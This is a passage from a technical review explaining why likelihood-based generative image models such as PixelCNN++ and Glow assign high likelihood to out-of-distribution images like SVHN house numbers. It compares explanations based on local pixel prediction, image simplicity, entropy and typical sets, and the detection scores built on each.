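Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide up the pixels instead of the dependencies. They came to the problem from genetics. An autoregressive model of bacterial DNA had an AUROC of only 0.626 on unfamiliar bacteria, and its likelihoods depended heavily on how many of the letters in a sequence were G or C, a proportion that says little about which bacterium it came from. They suspected that images have a similar background component, and assumed that each pixel belongs either to the background or to the content:

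log p(x) = Σ_background log p(x_d | x_<d) + Σ_content log p(x_d | x_<d)

Here x_<d stands for all the values before x_d. If the background sum is much larger than the other sum, an OOD image with a background that is easy to predict gets a high total log-likelihood regardless of its content.

On FashionMNIST and MNIST, the share of black pixels in an image correlated with its log-likelihood under PixelCNN++ at 0.85. Maps of each pixel's contribution to the log-likelihood showed that background pixels dominated the total in both datasets. This fits the local prediction argument, because a pixel is easiest to predict from its neighbours when the background is even.

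Nobody has labels for which pixels are background, so Ren and colleagues estimate the background sum with a second PixelCNN++. They train it on copies of the training images in which each value has a chance μ, typically between 0.1 and 0.3, of being replaced by a random one. The noise breaks up objects but leaves the general statistics of backgrounds largely in place. With p₀ for this background model, the score is the likelihood ratio

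LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models predict a background pixel equally well, its two terms cancel. The first model should predict content better than the second, provided the content resembles that of the training images.

The PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.20 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on SVHN. Its plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.095, and the ratio raised this to 0.931, averaged over ten training runs. For FashionMNIST against MNIST the AUROC went from 0.089 to 0.994. (For DNA the gain was smaller, to 0.755.)

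These results depend partly on how μ is set. Ren and colleagues tuned it using another OOD dataset, such as CIFAR-10 images converted to grey. Tuning on artificially corrupted FashionMNIST images instead gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. When Umapathi and colleagues repeated the method with their smaller PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.90 on SVHN but only 0.75 on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues object that many images do not divide neatly into background and content, and that there is no theoretical reason for random noise to remove exactly the content. Their own ratio avoids both problems by limiting the window directly.

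### Long-range information in the same sum

This evidence supports the claim that local predictability dominates the likelihood. It is weaker evidence that the factorisation causes this, because the chain rule can express any distribution, including one that gives images of house numbers almost no probability.

A few terms can decide the result even in a sum of thousands. If a colour value lies 100 levels from the centre of a single logistic curve with scale 0.5, the PixelCNN++ formula gives it a negative log-likelihood of about 287 bits. Nine such misses would cancel the advantage of roughly 2,500 bits that an average house number has over an average CIFAR-10 photograph. A model that made confident predictions from the global arrangement of CIFAR-10 photographs could therefore give a house number a low likelihood by being badly wrong about a few pixels. PixelCNN++ evidently does not do this.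 The small-window experiments suggest that distant context has no net effect on its likelihoods for SVHN.

The stirring and shaking results also support this view only in part. Umapathi and colleagues conclude that PixelCNN++ models are "exquisitely sensitive to long-range dependencies", and they recover the relevant information from the likelihoods of an ordinary trained model. The total likelihood obscures this information because images differ so much in local predictability.

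Changing the order of the pixels is another way to separate the factorisation from what a network has learned. If the predicted probabilities were exact, their product would be the same in any order. *Locally Masked Convolution for Autoregressive Models* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 model that averages 2.93 bits per dimension in its training order, which snakes back and forth through the rows. In ordinary row-by-row order, which it was not trained on, the same model averages 3.75. The difference of 0.82 bits comes entirely from the network's estimates, and it is as large as the gap between photographs and house numbers in the PixelCNN++ scores that Dalal and colleagues report.

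### The same failure without a pixel order

The Glow results of 2018 were already evidence against blaming the autoregressive design alone. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared Glow with PixelCNN++ directly. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution set, the AUROC was 0.126 for PixelCNN++ and 0.088 for Glow. Across nine pairs of datasets, the two models' AUROCs differed by at most 0.055.

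Glow's likelihoods are just as local. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained small Glow networks on 8 × 8 patches, and their likelihoods had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those of full Glow networks. Even likelihoods from a simple histogram of how far each pixel differs from the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood had a correlation above 0.83 with those of the full networks. They also combined pairs of images, taking the Fourier amplitudes (the strength of coarse and fine variation) from one and the phases (the arrangement of that variation) from the other. The combined image looks like the one that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the other.

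Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how a flow can reward local prediction without predicting pixels in sequence. Each layer of a flow such as RealNVP leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to compute a shift and a scale for the rest. Large scales raise the likelihood, but only where the shift closely cancels the pixel's value, which amounts to predicting that value. In many layers the unchanged pixels form a checkerboard, so every pixel to be predicted has known neighbours. A flow trained on FashionMNIST predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well. Flows had enough capacity to separate two datasets when explicitly trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore attribute the failure more to the architecture than to the training objective, and they found that narrowing the networks inside the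 layers improved detection of unfamiliar images.

Studies of models that do not predict pixel by pixel report related findings. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) studies models that score an image as a whole and reports that, without class labels, they too respond mainly to generic local correlations between pixels. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) concludes that, for variational autoencoders with several layers of codes, OOD images are in-distribution in their low-level features.

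The autoregressive design may still make the reliance on neighbours stronger. Umapathi and colleagues replaced the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around individual pixels with random values and measured how much the likelihood fell. It fell most for PixelCNN++, less for Glow and least for a variational autoencoder. Stirring and shaking also improved detection most for PixelCNN++ and least for the autoencoder. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from just three models, which also differ in other ways.

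Convolution may also be a cause, since PixelCNN++ and Glow both build their predictions from small filters. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which link every pixel to every other from the start. When trained on FashionMNIST, this network modelled the dataset much less well, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. But its AUROC for detecting MNIST images as unfamiliar was 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional version.

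That result does not extend to all models without convolutions. The multivariate Gaussian of Wang and colleagues has no filters and no pixel order, yet it did even worse on SVHN than PixelCNN++. Researchers studying diffusion models have also asked whether locality comes from the network or from the images. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that these models also behave as if they worked on local patches, and some researchers attributed this to the network's design. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) cites later work by Lukoianov and colleagues that traces this behavior mainly to correlations between pixels in the training images, which any model that fits those images well has to reproduce.

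## The view that simple images score high under any image model

Wang and colleagues tested a multivariate Gaussian, which has almost nothing in common with PixelCNN++, and it fails on the same pairs of datasets. The cause may therefore lie in the images. Images of house numbers are smoother and have less contrast than photographs of animals and vehicles. On this view, any model that fits the photographs reasonably well will encode smooth, low-contrast images in fewer bits, whether or not it predicts pixel by pixel.

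### Smaller variance around the same average

Nalisnick and colleagues asked when images from another source q get a higher average log-likelihood than images from the training source p*. They approximated the model's log-density around a point x₀ by a quadratic, averaged it over each source, and subtracted:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ gᵀ(μ_q − μ_p*) + ½ Tr[C(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

E is the average over the source in its subscript. At x₀, log p has slope g and curvature C (the matrix of second derivatives). Each μ is a source's average image, and each Σ describes how that source's colour values vary around x₀, individually and together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

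They then assumed that both sources have the same average image and used that image as x₀, which removes the slope term and leaves only curvature and variance. The assumption is roughly right for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN's average colour values all lie within the range of CIFAR-10's, although at some positions the two averages differ by more than 30 of the 256 levels. Where the log-density curves downwards, as it does around a peak, variance lowers the average log-density, so the source that varies less scores higher.

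To work out the curvature, Nalisnick and colleagues used their constant-volume Glow, which stretches the space equally around every image. They also ignored covariances between different colour values. SVHN's predicted advantage over CIFAR-10 is then

(1 / 2σ²) · [α₁²(61.9 − 49.6) + α₂²(59.2 − 52.7) + α₃²(68.1 − 53.6)]

The numbers in parentheses are the variances of the three colour channels, first for CIFAR-10 and then for SVHN. Each is a sum over the 1,024 pixel positions, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. In the first channel, 61.9 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 63 levels from the average, and 49.6 to about 56. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution at the end of the flow. Because squares are never negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the network has learned. That would explain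 why neither early stopping nor averaging five networks helped.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. For example, if a one-dimensional bell curve is fitted to a wide cloud of points, a narrower cloud with the same centre lies closer to the peak and gets a higher average density. A curve fitted to the narrow cloud gives low density to many points in the wide one, so the unfamiliar data no longer scores higher when the two datasets are swapped.

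Other results agree with this account. Among the colour datasets that Nalisnick and colleagues compared, ImageNet has the highest variance and SVHN the lowest, and the Glow model trained on ImageNet gives SVHN images higher likelihood than ImageNet images. When they reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving the colour values towards the middle grey of 128, the likelihood of both went up.

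The formula holds only for constant-volume flows, so it does not cover PixelCNN++ or even ordinary Glow, whose stretching varies from image to image. It also ignores the covariances, which is a serious omission because they capture the similarity of neighbouring pixels. If someone scrambled the pixels of every house number in the same way, the three variances would stay the same and the formula would still predict a high likelihood, but a model that relies on neighbouring pixels would predict the scrambled images badly.

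The Gaussian of Wang and colleagues fills part of this gap. Its log-density is exactly quadratic, and it includes the covariances:

log p(x) = constant − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Because the Gaussian's likelihood depends on the inverse of Σ, a deviation from the average lowers the likelihood most in the directions in which the training images vary least. In photographs these are the directions of fine detail, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. An image with less fine detail than the training photographs therefore scores high, whatever it shows. Wang and colleagues see the Gaussian's failure as a reason to doubt that the problem comes from a defect in deep models.

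### Compressed length as a measure of simplicity

Variance is a poor measure of how simple an image is, because a chessboard pattern has high variance but very little complexity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used compressed file size instead. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image, would be the ideal measure, but no algorithm can compute it. A lossless compressor gives an upper bound on it. Dividing the compressed size in bits by the number of colour values gives L(x), a complexity in bits per dimension. They tried PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF.

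They scored twelve datasets with models trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation between L(x) and log-likelihood was between −0.94 and −0.96 under PixelCNN++, depending on the compressor, and between −0.90 and −0.94 under Glow. The correlation was weaker for models trained on FashionMNIST, between −0.75 and −0.78. The twelve datasets include single-colour squares and random noise, and such extremes tend to strengthen a correlation.

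Serrà and colleagues also varied simplicity directly. They divided images of random noise into square blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and filled each block with its average colour. None of these images resembles a photograph, but the likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. Averaging over larger blocks also makes their colours more alike, so the images lose contrast as well as detail, and the experiment doesn't show which loss matters more.

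If complexity distorts the likelihood, subtracting it should help. Their score is

S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where D is again the number of colour values, and a higher S marks an image as more suspicious. A compressor that stores an image in b bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2^(−b). S is therefore a likelihood ratio, with a general-purpose compressor in the place of the background model that Ren and colleagues trained. It needs no further training and has no settings to tune apart from the choice of compressor.

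The table gives AUROCs for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The middle column gives the results of ranking images by compressibility alone, with the least compressible treated as the most suspicious. The last column uses FLIF.

| OOD images | Likelihood | Compressed length alone | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.006 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.929 |
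| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.483 | 0.535 |
| CelebA | 0.624 | 0.414 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.642 | 0.548 | 0.589 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.357 | 0.870 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compressed file size alone is almost exactly as bad as PixelCNN++ likelihood at telling house numbers apart from CIFAR-10 photographs. The two measures agree less on traffic signs. The sign compresses better than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 64% of random pairs, but PixelCNN++ gives the sign the lower likelihood in about 60% of pairs. Celebrities' faces also tend to compress better than the photographs but get lower likelihoods. Something other than simplicity must be lowering the likelihood of these images.

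The last column also suggests that likelihood reflects more than simplicity. If it reflected only simplicity, S would do no better than chance after the complexity was subtracted, but S detects house numbers with an AUROC of 0.929. How well S works depends on the compressor. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.965 with JPEG2000 but 0.787 with PNG. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, FLIF did best at 0.967, followed by PNG at 0.821 and JPEG2000 at 0.687.

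Wang and colleagues tested the same kind of ratio and found cases where it fails. It reached 0.86 for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, but only 0.39 for a PixelSNAIL trained on TinyImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10. They also built a test from pictures made by BigGAN, an image generator. The OOD pictures showed two ImageNet classes, and the in-distribution pictures were blends of the two. In one version the OOD pictures were slightly more complex than the in-distribution ones, and the ratio from an autoregressive model could not separate them at all. The ratio corrects for simplicity, so it helps little when the unfamiliar images are not the simpler ones.

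### Training on complex images only

CIFAR-10 contains plenty of plain skies and backgrounds, so a model might give smooth images high likelihood because it has seen many of them. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) tests this possibility. Five kinds of model all rank simple images from CIFAR-10's own test set near the top by likelihood and complex ones near the bottom. The study measures complexity by JPEG file size and by the average brightness difference between neighbouring pixels.

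The study then retrains three of the models, PixelCNN++, Glow and iGPT (a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence), on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihood. All three still give simpler images higher likelihood. In the most extreme version, the training set is just the one photograph that all three original models gave the lowest likelihood. Even then, the retrained model gives high likelihood to many simple images that it was not trained on.

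This result is strong evidence that the preference for simple images does not come from an abundance of simple training images. It is weaker evidence that the preference depends only on the images being compared. A model that fitted the one training photograph exactly would give every other image a probability of zero, so the result also reflects how neural networks generalise from their training data.

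*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the pattern for rectified flows, a newer type of model that generates images by moving noise along nearly straight paths. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) also finds it in recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where completely flat segments get the highest likelihoods and large artefacts get very low ones.

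### Squares of a single colour

Umapathi and colleagues agree that compressed length and likelihood go together for natural images, but they found artificial images for which this does not hold. They made square images, each filled with one randomly chosen colour, and scored them with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The squares all compressed to practically the same length, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to nearly 0, depending only on the colour. Some squares therefore scored far below the average CIFAR-10 photograph, which takes 8,970 bits under the original PixelCNN++, equivalent to a natural log-likelihood of about −6,200.

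Umapathi and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in images that repeat a sequence of random colours from pixel to pixel. As the length of the sequence varied, the compressed size ranged from about 250 to 25,000, but the log-likelihood hardly changed. These results held for PNG, JPEG and FLIF, and also when the researchers used whichever of the three gave the smallest file.

The objection shows that how well an image compresses is an unreliable guide to how well a model predicts it. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that simple images tend to score high. Serrà and colleagues also drew the colours of their plain squares at random, and the AUROC of 0.006 means that a random square had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in more than 99% of pairs. Very low scores for plain squares must have been rare under their PixelCNN++, which was larger than the one Umapathi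 and colleagues used.

### The entropy of the unfamiliar images

A general argument for the simplicity view needs no compressor. For any image x from a source q,

log₂ p(x) = log₂ q(x) − log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

Averaging both sides over images from q gives

average of log₂ p(x) = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

This is the same split as for the training source, with q in its place. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that the entropy term, which training can ignore, can differ widely between datasets. OOD images score higher on average whenever

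KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) < KL(p* ‖ p) + H(p*)

If q has much lower entropy than the training source, this can hold even when the model fits the training source far better than it fits q.

The Glow results of Nalisnick and colleagues make it possible to put numbers on the two terms. All figures are in bits per dimension.

| OOD images | Score under a model of the same images | Score under the other model | Difference | Other model's score on its own test images |
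|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.057 | 2.389 (CIFAR-10 model) | 0.332 | 3.464 |
| MNIST | 1.262 | 1.833 (FashionMNIST model) | 0.571 | 2.958 |

If the Glow trained on SVHN is a perfect model of house numbers, their entropy is 2.057 bits per dimension, and the mismatch KL(q ‖ p) with the CIFAR-10 model is only about 0.33 bits per dimension, or 1,020 bits per image. Low entropy would then explain the house numbers' high likelihood.

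No trained model is perfect, so the score of 2.057 is only an upper bound on the entropy of SVHN, and the true mismatch is at least 0.33 and could be much larger. On CIFAR-10, for instance, Glow's score is at least 0.66 bits above the entropy, judging by the Sparse Transformer's score of 2.80. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms separately, because estimating entropy in so many dimensions is an unsolved problem.

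An average can also hide variation, so they work out how often a single OOD image scores higher than an in-distribution one. They consider the difference in log-likelihood between two images, one drawn from each source. If this difference has a mean k times its standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the OOD image scores higher in at least 1 − 1/k² of such pairs, or 89% for k = 3.

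The decomposition also helps to explain why likelihood ratios work. With a second model r, such as a compressor or a background model, the average becomes

average of log₂ [p(x) / r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy of q cancels, leaving only how much better or worse p fits the images than r does. This helps detection if r fits the OOD images about as well as it fits the training images, or better.

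The decomposition holds for every model and every source, so it cannot show by itself that entropy causes the failure. Since a KL divergence is never negative, −H(q) is an upper bound on the average log-likelihood. Images from a high-entropy source must therefore score low on average, but images from a low-entropy source score high only if KL(q ‖ p) is small enough, which depends on the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that if a model matched the training source perfectly and the two sources had no image in common, KL(q ‖ p) would be infinite and the OOD images would have a probability of zero. They accept that poor fit may be part of the problem, because this does not happen with trained models.

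### Adding noise to raise the entropy

Kim and Yoon (2026) based an experiment on the decomposition in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. If the house-number images in SVHN score high because of their low entropy, adding random noise should remove the advantage. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, and added Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images. The AUROC rose quickly and came close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or roughly 2.5 of the 256 colour levels. Noise this faint hardly changes how a picture looks to a person.

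A real detector has no labels marking which images are OOD, so it cannot add noise to those alone. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, adds more noise to images that look less like the training set. It uses a standard image classifier pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from each image. The similarity λ is the highest cosine similarity between the test image's features and those of any training image. The noise has standard deviation (1 − λ)α, with α fixed at 0.4, and the score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image. In another version, with a smaller α, the flow receives only the noise.

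The table gives AUROCs for ResFlow, another normalising flow, on five pairs of datasets in both directions. The last column uses the similarity λ alone.

| Training images | OOD images | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
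| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM improves on the plain likelihood for all ten pairs. Kim and Yoon take the success of the noise-only version as a sign that entropy, rather than image content, mainly determines how a flow ranks images. But the similarity alone, shown in the last column, does about as well as SPEM or better on every pair, which suggests a simpler explanation. In the noise-only version, the strength of the noise depends only on λ, so a flow that gives stronger noise a lower likelihood will reproduce the ranking by similarity.

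Kim and Yoon tried to show that the flow contributes something to SPEM, though they do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone. They drew values of λ at random, without looking at the images, from distributions that gave λ alone an AUROC of about 0.76. With these values and a flow trained on SVHN, SPEM scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on three pairs. The flow did add information, but its plain likelihood had already reached 0.995 or more on the same pairs, so adding noise made the overall result worse.

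The first experiment, which added noise only to the house numbers, is better evidence for the role of entropy, though noise also changes how far the images' distribution is from the model's. Kim and Yoon's own results show that entropy alone does not explain the ranking. They trained Glow on several datasets and tested each model on pure noise of increasing strength. The model trained on CelebA began to reject the noise at about the same strength as the one trained on SVHN, and at a lower strength than the one trained on CIFAR-10, even though Kim and Yoon judge CelebA's entropy to be close to CIFAR-10's. They attribute the discrepancy to KL(q ‖ p), the term that depends on what the model has learned.

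## The view that the most probable images are not typical ones

Another explanation attributes the problem to the one-sided test instead of the model. The test assumes that familiar images have the highest likelihoods, but in high dimensions this is false even for distributions simple enough to write down exactly. A model trained on photographs could therefore be correct in giving a house number a high likelihood, and the error would be in treating high likelihood as a sign of familiarity. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) calls this the typical set hypothesis.

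### The typical set of a biased coin

If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10^(−13). In practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails is about 850 billion times less probable, but there are about 2.4 × 10^23 such sequences, so one of them comes up in 9% of attempts.

Information theory makes this precise. Let x₁, …, x_N be independent draws from a distribution p with entropy H. The sequence belongs to the typical set if

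H − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σₙ log₂ p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The middle expression is the average number of bits per draw, and the law of large numbers pushes it towards H as the sequence gets longer. For large enough N, the typical set therefore has a probability above 1 − ε. (This follows from a theorem called the asymptotic equipartition property.) The biased coin has an entropy of 0.811 bits per toss, which is also what a sequence with exactly 75 heads costs. All heads costs only 0.415 bits per toss, so it falls outside the set unless the tolerance is very loose.

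### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

The same thing happens with densities. Take a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in each of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a small photograph. At a distance r from the centre, its natural log-density is

log p(x) = constant − r²/2

For a random sample, r² is a sum of 3,072 squares that each average one, so r is close to √3072, or 55.4. About 99% of samples lie between 53.6 and 57.2 from the centre, so nearly all the probability is in a thin shell. The log-density at the centre is 3072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, which is about 2,216 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension. PixelCNN++ produces a gap of similar size between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, with the house numbers' log-likelihood higher by an average of 0.82 bits per dimension.

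Samples rarely fall near the centre because that region has so little volume. Doubling the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^3072, and out to a distance of about 55 from the centre, volume grows faster than density falls.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this view with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet no sample looks like it. They see a parallel in the all-black image, which had the highest likelihood under their FashionMNIST model although they never saw the model generate one.

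### High density with little probability

Unlike a Gaussian, the distribution of photographs is not thought to have a single peak. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to the case of house numbers. Informally, the probability of a region is its density times its volume, so a thin enough region can have a very high density and still almost never contain a sample.

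Their example is a mixture of two distant Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The first, which stands for the training images, has weight 1 − δ. It has width σ in two directions and a tiny width ε in the third. The second has the small weight δ, and it is wide in only one direction. Comparing the two peaks gives

density at second peak / density at first peak = [δ / (1 − δ)] · (σ / ε)

With δ = 0.001, σ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the second peak is about 100 times as high as the first, but only one sample in a thousand comes from its cloud. The effect is far stronger for images because they have thousands of dimensions. If the second cloud were half as wide as the first in each of 100 directions, that would raise its peak density by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, for the same weight.

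The 2018 Glow scores allow a rough estimate of how likely a model trained on CIFAR-10 is to generate a house number. On average, a house number takes about 1,020 more bits under this model than under one trained on SVHN. If the gap were the same for every house number, the CIFAR-10 model's density at each would be 2^(−1020) times the SVHN model's. The SVHN model's total probability cannot exceed one, so the CIFAR-10 model's total over all house numbers could not exceed 2^(−1020), or about 10^(−307). The real gap varies between images, so the real total may be much larger. Still, the calculation shows how a model can assign a house number a log-likelihood thousands of bits higher than a photograph's and never generate a house number.

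Kamkari and colleagues also found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to OOD images. This is good evidence that an image can have high likelihood under a model without being typical of the model's distribution, because the model's own samples are typical of that distribution by construction, even if it fits the data badly.

Kamkari and colleagues detect the thin regions by estimating an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the image can change without leaving the region of high density. For a flow, they count the directions in which a small change to the underlying vector changes the image appreciably. They flag an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936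 on SVHN and from 0.391 to 0.655 on CelebA. With a diffusion model, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.064 to 0.944. These AUROCs are somewhat inflated because they assume the best pair of thresholds for each rate of false alarms, which would take examples of OOD images to find. Kamkari and colleagues did not test autoregressive models, for which the dimension is harder to estimate.

A simpler measure of the same kind is how steeply the log-likelihood changes as the pixels change. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* reports that it achieves superior results on various benchmarks. It was erratic in the tests by Kamkari and colleagues, scoring 0.722 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, but 0.200 with the two datasets swapped. Plain likelihood scored 0.987 in the swapped case.

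The geometric account also explains the asymmetry between datasets. If the unfamiliar images filled more dimensions than the training images, a high density on them would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate them. But the account does not imply that the model is right. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no image in common, in which case the true density at a house number is close to zero. To explain why a model's thin regions contain house numbers, they point to the local features that Kirichenko and colleagues and Schirrmeister and colleagues studied.

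### Distance from the shell, and ensembles

Choi and colleagues made the Gaussian shell argument in 2018 and tested it. Glow turns each image into a vector that should follow a standard Gaussian, so the vector for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph should lie about 55.4 from the origin. They scored each image by its vector's distance from the sphere of that radius.

They also tried a score that has nothing to do with typicality. They trained five Glow models from different starting weights and computed

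WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

with both terms taken over the five models. WAIC stands for Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. The variance lowers the score of images on which the models disagree. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Likelihood | Distance from shell | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.075 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.756 | 0.229 | 0.997 |
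| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 0.938 | 0.123 | 0.956 |

Distance from the shell helped with house numbers but did worse than guessing on the other two datasets. One reason is that the photographs were not on the shell either. The models mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii between 42 and 54.

The success of WAIC puzzled Choi and colleagues. In a toy experiment, they fitted ten Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, and WAIC was highest at the centre, as was the likelihood. This meant that WAIC should not be able to measure typicality, yet it detected every kind of unfamiliar image in the table. They concluded that it was too early to attribute the failure on SVHN to typicality alone.

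That inference depends on a result that others could not reproduce. When Nalisnick and colleagues computed WAIC with five Glow models of their own, the SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or exceeded them. Changing the optimiser and stopping rule to match the original made no difference. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tried five flow-matching models, a newer kind of normalising flow that gradually transforms noise into images through a continuous process. WAIC had an AUROC of 0.332 on SVHN, and the variance between models was about the same for house numbers as for photographs. They suspect that flow-matching models give more stable likelihoods than Glow, which could explain their result but not the failed replication with Glow.

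### Testing images in batches

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition of the typical set into a test that works with any model that computes a likelihood. It takes a batch of M images and calculates

ε̂ = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − Ĥ |

where Ĥ estimates the model's entropy. A batch is suspicious if its average likelihood is too low or too high. To set the threshold, they drew 50 random batches of size M from held-out familiar images and took the value of ε̂ that 99% of these batches stayed below.

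In theory, Ĥ should be an average over images the model generates. Nalisnick and colleagues got better detection by averaging over the training images instead, because the likelihoods of generated images were more spread out. The test therefore measures how far a batch is from the training data's average score, which equals the model's entropy only if the model is accurate.

The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. In these experiments, the test also flagged between 1% and 5% of familiar batches. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces, and the PixelCNN is the gated version from 2016.

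| Model and training images | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Ten images are enough to detect the best-known failures. But a t-test for a difference in average likelihood did almost as well, with 44%, 100% and 100% in the first row. The gain seems to come from checking for a shift in either direction, which requires no theory of typical sets.

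The last row shows the limit of the method. Letters and clothes had almost the same distribution of likelihoods under the PixelCNN, so no batch size would help. The same happened with a Glow trained on CelebA, where the average for CIFAR-10 was even closer to the training average than the average for new faces was. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

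### What has to be independent

The theorem behind the typical set is about a long sequence of independent draws from one distribution. With images, each draw can be a whole image or a single pixel, and the two choices need different assumptions.

If each draw is an image, the sequence is a batch of images. These images must be independent and come from the same source, but a detector in practical use can rarely assume this. Choi and colleagues, for example, describe a service whose anonymous users each send a single image. A single unfamiliar image is also hard to detect in a mixed batch, because one house number among 24 photographs changes the batch's average log-likelihood under PixelCNN++ by only about 0.03 bits per dimension.

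If each pixel value counts as a draw, one image is a sequence of 3,072 draws, and a test could work on single images. Nalisnick and colleagues note that this is valid when the likelihood is a product of separate factors for each dimension, as it is for the Gaussian above. But the pixels of a photograph are not independent, nor are they identically distributed, since the top of a picture is more often sky than the bottom. The autoregressive factorisation does not solve this, because its factors depend on the earlier pixels.

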